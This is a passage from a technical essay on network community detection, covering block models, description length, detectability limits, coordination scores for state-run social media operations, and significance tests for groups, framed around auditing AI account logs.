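The groups in a block model also don't have to be communities, meaning sets of nodes that link mostly to each other. Peixoto (2017), in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling*, points out that the model can just as well describe a core with a periphery, or two sets of nodes where every link runs from one set to the other. Customers who never interact with each other but all contact the same few support accounts could form a group. An auditor looking for accounts that work together has to check the link probabilities as well as the membership list.

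The basic model expects all members of a group to have about the same number of links, so it tends to separate busy accounts from quiet ones. The degree-corrected version gives each account i its own activity level θᵢ. The expected number of links between accounts i and j, in groups r and s, is

θᵢ · θⱼ · λᵣₛ

If the activity levels θ in each group add up to 1, λᵣₛ is the expected number of links between two different groups, r and s. Suppose λᵣₛ is 20 and an account in group s has θ = 0.1. The expected number of links between that account and a busy account in group r with θ = 0.4 is 0.8, but it is only 0.1 for a quiet account in r with θ = 0.05.

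Peixoto illustrates the difference with links between political blogs during the 2004 US presidential campaign. When limited to two groups, the basic model divided the blogs into those with many links and those with few, while the degree-corrected model divided them into Republican and Democratic blogs.

### Counting the bits

To stop the model from copying the data, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each partition is once we have seen the network:

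P(b | A) = P(A | b) · P(b) / P(A)

Here P(b) is the partition's probability before we see any links, and P(A | b) averages over the possible link probabilities. P(A) is the same for every partition, so it does not affect which one is most probable given the links.

An efficient code uses −log₂ P bits to record an outcome of probability P. The most probable partition is therefore also the one with the smallest

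Σ = −log₂ P(A | b) − log₂ P(b)

The description length of a network is the number of bits needed to state the groups plus the number needed to state the network once the groups are known. *Urban Boundary Delineation from Commuting Data with Bayesian Stochastic Blockmodeling* (2024) uses this measure to draw the boundaries of urban areas.

For the eight accounts, we can use a simple code that lists the number of links within each group and between each pair of groups, and then which pairs of accounts are linked. The code assigns equal probability to every possible value at each step.

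| What the description states | One group | Two groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Group sizes | 0 | 2.81 |
| Who is in which group | 0 | 6.13 |
| Numbers of links | 4.86 | 9.70 |
| Which pairs are linked | 25.16 | 4.00 |
| Total bits | 33.02 | 25.64 |

With one group, there are about 37 million ways to place 13 links among 28 pairs, so specifying one of them takes 25.16 bits. With two groups, both cliques are complete, so the description only has to specify the link between them. That link could join any of 16 pairs, which takes 4 bits. The two-group description therefore saves about 21 bits on the links, which is more than the membership list takes.

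The two-group description is 7.4 bits shorter, which makes it about 2^7.4, or 166, times as probable as the one-group description. Peixoto advises against firmly rejecting an alternative when this ratio is small. A ratio of 2 would usually be too small to decide between the two descriptions.

The natural partition of the invented six-account log, {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}, had a modularity of 0.375. Describing the network with this partition takes 21.2 bits, while describing it with all six accounts in one group takes only 17.0, so the method rejects this partition. It therefore avoids grouping the two strangers D and E, but it also misses the real agent formed by A and B, because the log's four links are too little evidence to justify dividing the accounts.

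### Why a random network stays in one group

In the ring of six accounts, all of which have the same position, modularity is higher for two halves (0.17) than for a single group (0). But the description is shorter for a single group (18.9 bits) than for the halves (24.9 bits), and no other partition of the ring has a shorter description than the single group.

For random networks in general, the reason is that no code can give short descriptions to more than a small fraction of them. Suppose there are M equally likely networks, so identifying one takes log₂ M bits. At most one in 2^k of them can have a description at least k bits shorter than that. For a saving of 20 bits, that is about one in a million. The limit holds however many partitions we search, because every description has to include its partition. Describing the network as one group already takes close to log₂ M bits, so a false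 split is unlikely to shorten the description by much. Modularity has no equivalent penalty for choosing one partition out of trillions.

Peixoto applied the method to the network of American college football teams and found ten groups, which matched the known conferences except for a few teams. When he placed the same number of links at random, the shortest description had one group. By contrast, modularity found many groups in randomized versions of 263 real networks.

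The method can also separate groups that modularity maximization merges. In *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, Peixoto generated a network with 30 groups, and modularity maximization found 18. When he added a larger group, modularity maximization merged small groups and split the large one. A block model restricted to groups with dense internal links recovered every group in both networks. These tests favour the method, though, because he had generated both networks from a block model.

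### How sixteen methods performed on 572 real networks

Real networks rarely come with a reliable list of their true groups. So in *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset tested whether the groups an algorithm finds help to predict links it has not seen. They ran 16 methods on 572 networks, of which about a third were biological, about a fifth social and about a fifth economic.

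They removed some of the links at random, ran a method on the rest, and used its groups to score how likely each pair of nodes was to be linked. They then measured two things:

- Link prediction: how well the scores separated the removed links from pairs that had never been linked.
- Link description: how well the scores separated the remaining links from unlinked pairs.

A method that overfits treats noise as structure, so it describes the links it was given well but predicts the removed links poorly. A method that underfits misses structure and does both description and prediction poorly. No method can do both perfectly, because a perfect description gives low scores to all the pairs that look unlinked, and those pairs include the removed links.

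Eleven methods went through these tests. The other five were left out because they had trouble converging, took too much computation, or nearly duplicated another method. The table gives seven of the results.

| Method | Link prediction | Link description | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | poor | good | overfits |
| Infomap | moderate | moderate | overfits |
| Modularity, consensus of many partitions | poor | poor | underfits |
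| Description length, basic block model | good | poor | underfits |
| Description length, degree-corrected | very good | moderate | fits well |
| Newman and Reinert's Bayesian method, basic | very good | moderate | fits well |
| Newman and Reinert's Bayesian method, degree-corrected | moderate | very good | overfits slightly |

In these tests, reporting only the groups on which many good partitions agree gave far fewer groups than would have been best for either task. This consensus result matters for audits because such reporting is an obvious precaution.

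The last four rows show that using a block model does not guarantee a good fit. Degree correction improved one method and made the other worse, partly because the two methods convert groups into link scores differently. Ghasemian and colleagues checked for this by repeating the tests with a common scoring rule.

No method was best in every test, and each was the best, or within 0.05 AUC of the best, for some networks at some share of removed links. Nearly all did about equally well on social networks, which may be the closest match to a network of interacting accounts. The researchers ignored the weights and directions of links, which an AI log would normally provide.

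### Describing a network and explaining how it arose

Peixoto distinguishes descriptive methods, which summarize where the links are, from inferential methods, which estimate the process that produced them. He argues that modularity is only descriptive. It finds groups even in random networks, although its comparison with a random network makes the result look like an inference.

Modularity always puts the separate pieces of a disconnected network in different groups. Peixoto considers it a mistake to assume that each piece is a group, because sparse random networks also split into pieces. If few accounts in a log meet the rule for a link, an audit that makes this assumption could report every pair of accounts linked by chance as an agent.

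Other researchers defend descriptive methods because people divide networks for different purposes. Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017), in *Different approaches to community detection*, argue that comparing algorithms on benchmarks with one form of community can mislead, since the algorithms may have different purposes. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) calls the variety of definitions of community a strength, because different processes generate different networks.

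The defence is sound for many tasks. An engineer who wants to split a network across ten computers, with little traffic between them, needs a good division even if the network is random. *20 years of network community detection* (2022) treats methods based on random walks, such as Infomap, as a separate major class. These methods could help a safety team estimate where a malicious instruction would spread among AI agents, regardless of how the links between the agents arose.

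An audit can use a descriptive method in the same way, for example to decide which accounts one investigator should review together. Ghasemian and colleagues also accept that an overfitting method may be preferable if a later step removes the false groups. But a report that certain accounts form one agent is a claim about what produced their activity, which a descriptive method cannot support by itself.

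### Small groups can still disappear

Adding description length for each group also creates a resolution limit. Peixoto demonstrates this with 64 cliques of ten nodes each, with no links between the cliques. The shortest description under the basic method has 32 groups, each made of two cliques.

The cause is the table of link numbers, which needs B(B + 1)/2 entries for B groups, one for each group and each pair of groups. That is 528 entries for 32 groups and 2,080 for 64. By Peixoto's formulas, separating the cliques would shorten the description of the links by about 3,000 bits but lengthen the membership list by about 700 and the table by about 2,700, so the merged description is shorter. Nearly all the entries in the larger table are zero, but the method treats every possible table as equally likely at the start, so a table of mostly zeros takes as many bits to describe as any other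 table of that size.

As a result, the basic (flat) version can find at most on the order of √N groups among N nodes. For a million accounts, √N is 1,000. If the log consisted of 50,000 groups of 20 accounts, the method would have to merge most of them.

The nested version shortens the description of the table. It treats each group as a node in a smaller network and describes that network with another block model, which sorts the groups into larger groups. It repeats this until one group remains, and also chooses the number of levels by description length. On the 64 cliques, it finds all 64 groups and gives a shorter total description than the flat version.

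In the nested version, the maximum number of groups grows in proportion to N/log N, where N is the number of accounts. For a million accounts, this is about 72,000 with the natural logarithm, up to a constant factor. The nested version still protects against finding groups in random networks, because every level adds to the length of the description.

For an audit, this is a large improvement on both modularity and the flat version. The method can return many small groups, but the data may still contain too little evidence for any particular one, and no method can detect groups below a certain strength.

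On the political blogs, the top level of the hierarchy separated the two parties, and the best of three models found 20 smaller groups at the bottom. The upper levels of a similar hierarchy from an AI log might reflect languages or industries, so calling them larger agents would be unjustified.

### False groups from a wrong model

These methods protect against false groups on the assumption that links would be independent if there were no groups. If something else makes links cluster, adding groups may shorten the description even though no groups produced the data.

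Two people with a mutual friend are likely to meet, which network scientists call triadic closure because it closes a triangle. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018) combines triadic closure with a slight preference for similar people in a mathematical model fitted to friendship and communication data. Under some conditions, triadic closure greatly amplified that preference. AI agents that reply to whoever appears in a thread they have already joined could produce the same effect. A basic block model cannot represent triadic closure, so it can only account for the extra triangles with groups. *Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks* (2021) adds triadic closure to the block model.

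The method can make even worse errors when the log is first turned into a network of accounts. In an earlier example, 300 accounts each opened one obscure website, and three visitors per site produced 100 separate triangles. Describing this network as one group takes about 2,620 bits with the simple code used above. Treating each triangle as a group takes only about 2,080 bits with a block model that has two probabilities, one for all links within groups and one for all links between them. The method would therefore report 100 groups with overwhelming confidence, although the visitors have no connection to one another.

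An auditor can avoid this error by modelling the original table of accounts and sites. If each site had three visitors, listing which accounts visited each site takes about 1,780 bits. Grouping the accounts by site requires a membership list of about the same length, so the groups don't shorten the description and the method doesn't report them.

Researchers are still developing models for such two-sided (bipartite) data. *Inference for microbe–metabolite association networks using a latent graph model* (2025) groups microbes separately from the chemicals associated with them. It reports that a standard block model tends to put both kinds of node in the same group, and that the bipartite version is faster and more accurate. *Bi-SCORE for Weighted Bipartite Networks with Application in Knowledge Source Discovery* (2025) adds degree correction and link weights, so its method could represent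 how often each account used each tool. Neither method was designed for AI logs, where accounts and tools would take the place of microbes and chemicals.

Bursts of activity are also a problem because a block model that counts messages treats each message as separate evidence. *Decentralised Federated Learning over Temporal Networks* (2026), which simulates learning across changing networks, describes self-exciting activity, in which each contact between two nodes makes another more likely soon afterwards. If each message triggers an average of 0.9 further messages, a spontaneous message starts a burst of about ten messages on average.

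Suppose some accounts happen to contact each other slightly more than they contact the rest. Treating them as a separate group would shorten the description of the messages by 5 bits, but stating the groups would add 30 bits, so the method correctly reports no group. If each message is replaced by a burst of ten, the split shortens the description of the messages by about 50 bits, while stating the groups still adds about 30. The method now reports a group, although the accounts have made no more independent decisions to contact each other than before.

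Models that combine groups with self-exciting activity could correct for this, but they need far more computation. *Spectral clustering for dependent community Hawkes process models of temporal networks* (2025) notes that if contact between any two nodes can trigger contact between any others, fitting the model becomes intractable even with about 100 nodes. Earlier researchers kept fitting manageable by letting contacts trigger others only within the same pair of groups. A model with that restriction would miss an operator whose accounts trigger activity outside that pair.

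The 2025 paper and Bi-SCORE both use spectral clustering, which finds groups from the main patterns in the table of links. It is more practical for larger datasets because it avoids a long search through partitions, but the calculation itself does not penalize extra groups. In tests by Ghasemian and colleagues, spectral methods overfitted some networks and underfitted others, and on large networks they sometimes found more groups than should in theory be recoverable. For a log with millions of accounts, an auditor could use a spectral method to propose groups and then compare their description length with that of a single group.

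## How small or faint a group can be and still be found

Even a method that never reports false groups can find a real one only if the group leaves enough evidence in the data. For simple models of networks, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much evidence is enough. A recent study applied similar calculations to 26 real operations on social media. It found that a search nearly always returns an unusually dense group of accounts, even when that group is not the operation.

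### Groups that leave no recoverable trace

Suppose a stochastic block model produces a network of n accounts in two equal groups. The probability of a link is c_in/n within a group and c_out/n between groups. The average account then has c_in/2 links to its own group and c_out/2 to the other, so the mean degree is c = (c_in + c_out)/2. If accounts link mostly within their own group, the groups in a large network are detectable only if

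(c_in − c_out)/2 > √c

The left side is the average account's surplus of links to its own group. The right side is roughly how much the number of links varies by chance from one account to the next.

*The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection* (Moore, 2017) gives an example with c_in = 5 and c_out = 1. The average account has 2.5 links to its own group and 0.5 to the other, a surplus of 2. This is more than the square root of the mean degree (√3, or about 1.73), so a fast method can label the accounts better than chance. If we change the values to 4.5 and 1.5, the mean degree is still 3 but the surplus falls to 1.5. That is below 1.73, so no method can recover the groups, even though accounts still link to their own group three times as often as to the other.

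Physicists predicted this threshold in 2011 with non-rigorous arguments. *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2012) proved that the task is impossible below the threshold, even with unlimited computing time. Below the threshold, even if we know one account's group, the chance that another given account shares it remains one half, whatever the network looks like. *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2013) then proved that a fast method succeeds above the threshold.

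Below the threshold, no test can reliably tell whether the network has groups at all. In the example with a surplus of 1.5, a large network with groups contains about 5.1 triangles on average, compared with 4.5 in a random network of the same density. These numbers do not grow with the network, so collecting more accounts does not help. Counting triangles gives a guess only slightly better than a coin toss.

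The groups are nevertheless real, and with the membership list we would see that 75% of the links lie inside them. But accidental partitions look even better. According to calculations that Moore cites, a random network in which every node has three links can typically be split into halves with about 89% of the links inside them. Moore shows one such network with 300 links. One search found a split with 38 links between the halves and another found a split with 36, but the two splits agreed about as often as they would by chance.

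A poor rule for drawing links can push a group below the threshold. If the rule in the detectable example adds an average of 1.5 coincidental links per account, spread evenly over both groups, the surplus stays at 2. But the mean degree rises to 4.5 and its square root to 2.12, so the groups become undetectable.

Denser networks reveal fainter groups. With a mean degree of 3, about 79% of links must lie inside the two groups, but with a mean degree of 100, 55% is enough. Nadakuditi and Newman (2012), in *Graph spectra and the detectability of community structure in networks*, calculated how accurate a fast version of modularity maximization is in dense networks. If s is the surplus divided by √c, their formula for the share of accounts it classifies correctly simplifies to

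Φ(√(s² − 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. With a mean degree of 100, the method does no better than guessing when 55% of links lie inside the groups. It classifies 75% of accounts correctly at 56%, and 96% at 60%. Simulations with 100,000 nodes matched the formula except very close to the threshold.

With q equal groups, the condition for this kind of fast recovery becomes c_in − c_out > q√c. *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026) recounts that with five or more groups, a slow search can sometimes succeed where fast methods are believed to fail. Moore gives an example with five groups whose members link only to other groups. A search through all partitions could find these groups once the mean degree exceeds about 13.2, but the known fast methods need a mean degree of 16.

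The threshold also applies only to a moderate number of groups of equal size. *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (2016) notes that detection below it is possible when groups differ in size, and *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (2025) proves that fast recovery below it is possible when there are enough groups. An audit usually looks for one small group among many unrelated accounts, so it needs a different calculation.

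### From pairs of accounts to a block of raised scores

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Letizia Iannucci, Antonis Matakos and Mikko Kivelä make that calculation for accounts that act on the same items at nearly the same time. They give each pair of accounts a score in four steps:

1. For each item that both accounts acted on, take every action by one account and measure the wait until the other's next action on that item. Average the waits in both directions.
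2. Use a null model to randomize the times 100 times, without changing which items each account acted on. If r of the random versions have an average wait no longer than the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/101.
3. Combine the p-values for all the items the pair shares.
4. Turn the combined p-value into a score, −ln p − 1.

Because step 1 uses averages, it doesn't need a fixed time window, such as one minute, which might suit reposts but not replies. Step 3 uses Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values and then corrects for how small such products tend to be.

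If the null model is right, the scores of independent accounts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.31, and a p-value of 0.05 gives 2.0. A single shared item can score at most 3.62, because the smallest p-value that 100 random versions can produce is 1/101.

The scores can be put in a table with a row and a column for every account. If k accounts coordinate and we list them first, their scores form a square block in one corner with a raised average. Iannucci and colleagues call this average the signal, μ. In a real table the accounts are in no useful order, so the raised scores are scattered among the others. Finding them is known as the planted submatrix problem.

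### When detection is impossible, hard or easy

Suppose 50 of 10,000 accounts coordinate. They form 1,225 of the roughly 50 million possible pairs. If all the accounts were independent, about 2.5 million pairs would still have p-values below 0.05, so the group's pairs are hard to distinguish individually. A test has to use the fact that these pairs all involve the same 50 accounts.

The most direct test adds up the scores inside every possible set of 50 accounts and checks whether the highest total is too high for chance. There are about 10¹³⁵ such sets, so nobody could run it. Two fast tests are available instead:

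- The sum test adds all the scores in the table. By chance, the total varies by about 7,070, and the group adds 1,225μ. The signal must therefore reach 5.77 before the group adds as much as one standard deviation.
- The spectral test calculates the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest single pattern in it. The group's own contribution is 49μ, and it becomes visible above the random scores only when it exceeds √10,000 = 100. The signal must therefore exceed 2.04.

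For k coordinating accounts among n, the boundaries are

any test: μ = the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)) and √2 · n/k²

sum test: μ = √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

spectral test: μ = √n / (k − 1)

For a group of 50 accounts among 10,000, the first formula gives a signal of 0.47. Iannucci and colleagues call detection impossible below this value, easy above 2.04 (the lower of the two fast tests' boundaries in this case), and hard in between. Under their model, about 13% of the group's pairs have p-values below 0.05 at a signal of 0.47, and 37% do at 2.04.

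| Coordinating accounts | Boundary for any test | Boundary for the fast tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 among 10,000 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 100 among 10,000 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 500 among 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 50 among 1,000,000 | 0.64 | 20.4 |

Large groups have no hard range, because adding up all the scores works about as well as any test could. Small groups in a huge log are the worst case for an auditor. Going from 10,000 accounts to a million barely changes the signal needed to find a small group in principle, but fast tests need a signal ten times as strong. If an auditor has an independent reason to search only part of the log, such as the accounts that used one unusual tool, fast tests can find much fainter groups.

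"Impossible" and "hard" are used loosely here. Below 0.47, the probabilities of a false alarm and of missing the group must add up to at least 0.34, so a test could still be right more often than not. Between 0.47 and 0.66, nobody has proved whether any test works reliably. At 0.66 and above, searching through all sets works reliably.

For groups smaller than √n, which is 100 accounts here, "hard" means only that the sum and spectral tests fail. For larger groups, Iannucci and colleagues make a stronger claim, but it depends on the planted clique conjecture, which is widely believed but unproved. The conjecture concerns a clique hidden in a network where every other pair of nodes has an even chance of a link. Exhaustive search can find a clique of about 27 nodes among 10,000, but the conjecture is that no fast algorithm can find cliques much smaller than √n in large networks.

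Better algorithms can still lower the boundary by a constant factor. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives a fast method that works for cliques as small as about 0.33√n, whereas the plain spectral test needs √n. If something similar works for coordination scores, an auditor may be able to find 50 accounts among 10,000 with a signal below 2.04.

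### Four definitions of chance

Iannucci and colleagues compared these predictions with data from 26 operations that a social media platform had attributed to state actors. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) had added about 303,000 control accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates. The operations range from 5 to 3,658 accounts, so the boundaries differ greatly. If every account were in one table, the fast tests would need a signal of about 5 to detect the Qatari operation (29 accounts and 19,481 controls), but only 0.0015 to detect the largest Emirati one (3,658 accounts and 10,545 controls).

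The researchers looked at seven kinds of action: hashtags, links, mentions, and replies and reposts, with the last two each matched once by post and once by the post's author. Together with a combined view of each operation, this gave 199 cases. For each case, they used the average score of the labelled accounts' pairs as the signal to predict whether detection would be easy.

They did this with four null models, which differ in what they keep when they randomize the times:

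- **Uniform-modality:** spreads actions evenly over the whole period in which anyone performed that kind of action.
- **Uniform-account:** spreads each account's actions evenly over that account's own active period.
- **Account-activity:** keeps the date of each action and redraws the hour from the account's usual hours on that day of the week.
- **Item-virality:** redraws each time from the times at which all accounts acted on the same item.

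They also tested whether a search could find the labelled accounts. The spectral method picks the accounts that contribute most to the table's strongest pattern. The researchers measured its success by F₁, which combines precision (the share of the returned accounts that belong to the operation) with recall (the share of the operation's accounts that it returns):

F₁ = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

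It is 0 if none of the returned accounts is right and 1 if the method returns exactly the operation.

| Null model | Average score of control pairs (median case) | Average score of labelled pairs (mean over cases) | Cases judged easy | Median F₁, single kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 0.055 | 3.43 | 84% | 0.36 |
| Uniform-account | 0.021 | 2.57 | 81% | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | 0.005 | 0.73 | 54% | 0.24 |
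| Item-virality | −0.002 | 0.37 | 36% | 0.18 |

Control pairs should average 0 under a correct null model, so the last two models are better calibrated than the others. But they also give the labelled accounts much lower scores, because coordinated accounts share patterns that these models don't count as evidence of coordination. If one team runs 50 accounts during the same office hours, the account-activity model treats those hours as the accounts' normal habits.

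The item-virality model has a more extreme problem when only two accounts in the data share an item. Suppose two accounts repost the same post one minute apart. The model redraws both times from the two recorded times, so the random versions have a gap of either zero or one minute. None has a longer gap than the real one, so the p-value is 1. Many posts and links had only two users in the data, partly because the controls were only a sample. Under this model, 100 of the 199 cases showed no signal.

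None of the four models keeps both an account's habits and an item's popularity. They also test only timing, whereas Silva and colleagues test whether accounts choose the same items unusually often. Accounts that share the same rare links days apart could go undetected by a timing test but still look suspicious in Silva and colleagues' test.

Iannucci and colleagues compared the spectral method with 20 earlier ones on the same operations. For reposts of the same post, it reached a median F₁ of 0.62 under the uniform-account model, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. Across all kinds of action, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.39. The comparison is also imperfect because the methods had different help, none of which an auditor would have. The spectral method received the true number of labelled accounts, while each earlier method was scored on whichever of its groups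 best matched the operation.

### Dense groups that are not the operation

An auditor without labels would have to judge a returned group by whether it is denser than chance allows. Iannucci and colleagues checked how well this works. They shuffled the scores among the pairs 100 times and tested whether the real table's largest eigenvalue was higher than in the shuffled tables. They separately checked whether the spectral method's group contained more of the operation's accounts than a random group of the same size would. These are the results under the account-activity model:

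| Prediction | Cases | Spectral test rejects chance | Group beats a random one | Median F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 51 | 46 | 18 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 24 | 21 | 7 | 0.00 |
| Easy | 107 | 105 | 76 | 0.56 |
| No signal | 17 | 16 | 10 | 0.17 |

The test rejected chance in 98% of the easy cases and in 90% (46 of 51) of the cases classed as impossible, where the median F₁ was zero. A significant result is therefore almost no help in judging whether the search has found the operation. The other three null models gave similar results. Under the item-virality model, for example, the test rejected chance in all 14 impossible cases.

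The returned groups were also usually denser than the operations. When the researchers combined all kinds of action, the pairs in the spectral method's group typically scored 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the labelled pairs, depending on the null model. But only 4% to 22% of the accounts in a typical group belonged to the operation, so an auditor who reported the densest group would usually have accused mostly control accounts.

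False groups could appear because the planted-block model treats pair scores as independent, although pairs that share an account have related scores. If one account's timing does not fit the null model, all its pairs may score too high together. Shuffling the scores breaks up this pattern, so the real table looks significant by comparison even without any coordination.

Some of the dense groups may also be coordinated, but not by the state in question. Seckin and colleagues warn that their control accounts may include, for example, spammers who promote a cryptocurrency with a hashtag that the operation also used. Under these labels, finding those spammers would count as an error. Such a group might be worth reporting in an audit, but the auditor could not tell from its density whether it consists of spammers, the operation's accounts, or people reacting to the same news.

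The predictions are more useful than the density test, because the spectral method rarely succeeded outside the easy cases. But they are not exact. The method's group beat a random one in 18 of the 51 impossible cases, when about three would be expected by luck. One reason is that most pairs share no items and so have no p-value. The researchers gave these pairs a score of 0, which adds no noise, so the true boundaries may be lower than the formulas suggest. The method also failed to beat a random group in 31 of the 107 easy cases. The boundaries are for detecting that a group exists, and identifying its members can be harder.

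An auditor also cannot make these predictions for a hidden group, because measuring the group's signal requires knowing its members. But before a search, the auditor can use the formulas to list the group sizes and signals that the search would miss.

### Combining several kinds of action

A group may coordinate its hashtags, links and reposts, with each signal too faint to detect on its own. If the signal is equally strong in M kinds of action and the scores are independent, adding the scores multiplies the signal by M but the random variation only by √M. Every detection boundary is then divided by √M. With seven kinds of action, the fast tests could detect 50 accounts among 10,000 at a signal of 0.77 in each kind, instead of 2.04 with only one.

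*Enhanced detectability of community structure in multilayer networks through layer aggregation* (2015) had found the same rate for networks that record several kinds of link between the same nodes. The gain depends on the group appearing in enough of them. According to *Super-resolution community detection for layer-aggregated multilayer networks* (2016), the smallest detectable group among N nodes is proportional to

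√(NL) / T

where L is the number of networks added together and T is the number in which the group appears. With seven networks, a group that appears in all of them can be 62% smaller than in a single network. A group that appears in only two has to be 32% larger, because the other five add noise. Adding all seven helps only if the group appears in at least three.

The 26 operations were closer to the unfavourable case. Pairs that shared any items did so in an average of only 1.34 of the seven kinds of action, and different accounts took part in different kinds. Combining the evidence made more operations easy according to the formulas, 18 to 23 of the 26 depending on the null model. The four null models also agreed on the prediction for 65% of operations, compared with 22% of cases with a single kind of action. But every operation that was easy with the combined evidence was already easy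 in at least one kind of action.

The members were harder to find when the search combined several kinds of action. Under the account-activity model, a search given the number of labelled accounts had a median F₁ of 0.64 in the easy cases with a single kind of action. This fell to 0.12 when the search combined the p-values and 0.29 when it added the scores. The comparison is not quite fair, because the combined search had to find nearly the whole operation in a larger population. Still, an auditor should search each kind of action separately as well as all of them together.

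### Why the labelled data may flatter the methods

The two uniform null models are the least realistic, yet they recovered the operations best. Iannucci and colleagues suspect this is because of how the data were collected. Seckin and colleagues had the full history of each account in an operation, often several years, but at most 100 posts from each control account, all from dates when the operation was active.

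Suppose two accounts repost the same post an hour apart. If their recorded activity covers one day, two random times would be at least that close about 8% of the time. If it covers three years, the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000. The uniform-account model would therefore give two accounts from an operation a far more suspicious score than two control accounts, even if both pairs behaved identically.

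The control accounts also came from searches for the operations' hashtags. Operations that used other tactics may have poorly matched controls, and popular hashtags tend to bring in unusually active accounts.

The sample of operations may also be biased, because it includes only those the platform had already caught and may miss those that imitate ordinary timing better. So neither the 36% nor the 84% of cases judged easy is a reliable estimate of the share of hidden groups an audit could find, even on social media.

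## Testing groups that were found by searching

An auditor can't use an ordinary significance test to determine which of the dense groups found by a search could be due to chance, because the test assumes that the auditor picked the group before looking at the links.

Suppose a network has 1,000 unrelated accounts, and every pair has a 1% chance of a link. If the auditor names three accounts in advance, the probability that all three link to each other is 0.01³, or one in a million. But there are about 166 million ways to choose three accounts out of 1,000, so we should expect about 166 such triangles. A search for dense groups will find these triangles, and an ordinary test will give each a p-value of one in a million.

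### Groups that come from outside the network

The ordinary test is valid if the groups come from other information. A provider could group accounts by payment card, for example, and check whether accounts on the same card link to each other unusually often. Franke and Wolfe (2016), in *Network modularity in the presence of covariates*, worked out how modularity varies by chance in this case. Their null model works like the degree-corrected block model with a single group, so links are independent and depend only on the two accounts' activity levels. They derive a correction b and a standard deviation s, and prove that in large networks

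(Q − b) / s

follows a standard bell curve. The network must not be too sparse, no single account may dominate it, and there must be far fewer groups than accounts.

They checked this on four real networks, ranging in size from 105 political books to 36,297 physicists. In networks simulated from the null model, the p-values had a mean of 0.50 to 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.29 to 0.30, almost exactly what evenly spread p-values would have. In the real networks, outside groupings such as political alignment all gave p-values below one in a million.

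Li and Qi (2019), in *Asymptotic distribution of modularity in networks*, keep the network fixed and assign the group labels at random. One of their examples is a karate club whose 34 members split into two clubs after a dispute. The split has a modularity of 0.372, compared with an average of −0.025 for random labels, which gives a z-score of 8.2. This is a fair test because the members made the split themselves.

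Li and Qi, like McDiarmid and Skerman, warn against comparing a partition found by maximizing modularity with random partitions. For example, in a random network of 10,000 nodes with a mean degree of 10, the best partition has a modularity of about 0.31 by Reichardt and Bornholdt's estimate. By Li and Qi's formula, the modularity of random labels for ten equal groups would have a standard deviation of 0.0013. The best partition of a network with no real groups would therefore get a z-score of about 230, far above the karate club's.

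*On inference for modularity statistics in structured networks* (Mitra, Prasad and Cape, 2024) derives normal distributions for modularity in networks that have groups, assuming that the analyst can recover those groups perfectly. These distributions help researchers compare two such networks, but they don't give a false-alarm rate for a network without groups.

### Testing one community at a time

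Comparing the best partition with the best partitions of rewired networks accounts for the search, but gives only one p-value for the whole partition. Lancichinetti, Radicchi and Ramasco (2009) test each community separately in *Statistical significance of communities in networks*. They reason that a search in a random network will already have pulled the best-connected nodes into the group, so the group's weakest member should be about as strongly tied to it as the best node left outside. If the weakest member's ties are clearly stronger, the group is hard to explain by chance.

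The test has four steps:

1. Keep the links inside the group and rewire all the others at random, preserving every node's degree.
2. For each node, calculate r, the probability that it would have at least as many links to the group as it really has.
3. Find the two members with the highest r, which are the weakest members.
4. Calculate how often the best of the available nodes would do at least as well as the weakest member.

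For step 2, suppose that nodes outside the group have M link ends in total, and that E of these connect to the group. A node with d links then has k links to the group with probability

C(E, k) · C(M − E, d − k) / C(M, d)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The value r adds up these probabilities for the observed k and everything above it. (For a member, one first takes it out of the group.)

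In step 4, let r₁ belong to the weakest member and r₂ to the second weakest. For a group of n nodes in a network of N, the result is

c = 1 − [ (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₂) ]^(N − n + 1)

Lancichinetti and colleagues call this the C-score and treat 0.05 or less as significant. In a group of 20 among 1,000 accounts, with r₁ = 0.001 and r₂ = 0.0001, even the weakest member looks remarkable on its own. But the search had 981 accounts to choose from for that place, so the C-score is 0.59. For the group to be significant, r₁ would have to be below about 0.00015.

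Lancichinetti and colleagues applied the method to groups of 20 nodes that modularity maximization had found in random networks of 100 nodes, and it correctly identified them as not significant. They also planted one group of 32 nodes in networks of 128 nodes with an average of 16 links each. The group stopped being significant once about half of its members' links led outside the group, because by then a search could find equally dense groups in a random network.

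One misplaced node can make a real group fail the C-score test. The two halves of the karate club have C-scores of 0.96 and 0.99, although the club did split that way. The researchers therefore added a B-score, which repeats the calculation for the two weakest members together, then the three weakest, and so on, and keeps the lowest probability. The two halves have B-scores of 0.005 and 0.004. Keeping the lowest of many probabilities is itself a small search, but the B-score stayed close to a simulated reference curve in the test with planted groups.

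Testing each group separately suits an audit better than computing a single p-value for the whole network, because an auditor can accept one group and dismiss its neighbours. Among twelve known groups of college football teams, for example, eight were significant, with scores close to zero, and four were not. But the null model preserves only each node's degree, so strangers who form a triangle because they visited the same obscure website would still pass. The test also corrects only for the search that assembled one group, so an auditor who tests thousands of groups needs a further correction.

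### Why holding back half the accounts does not help

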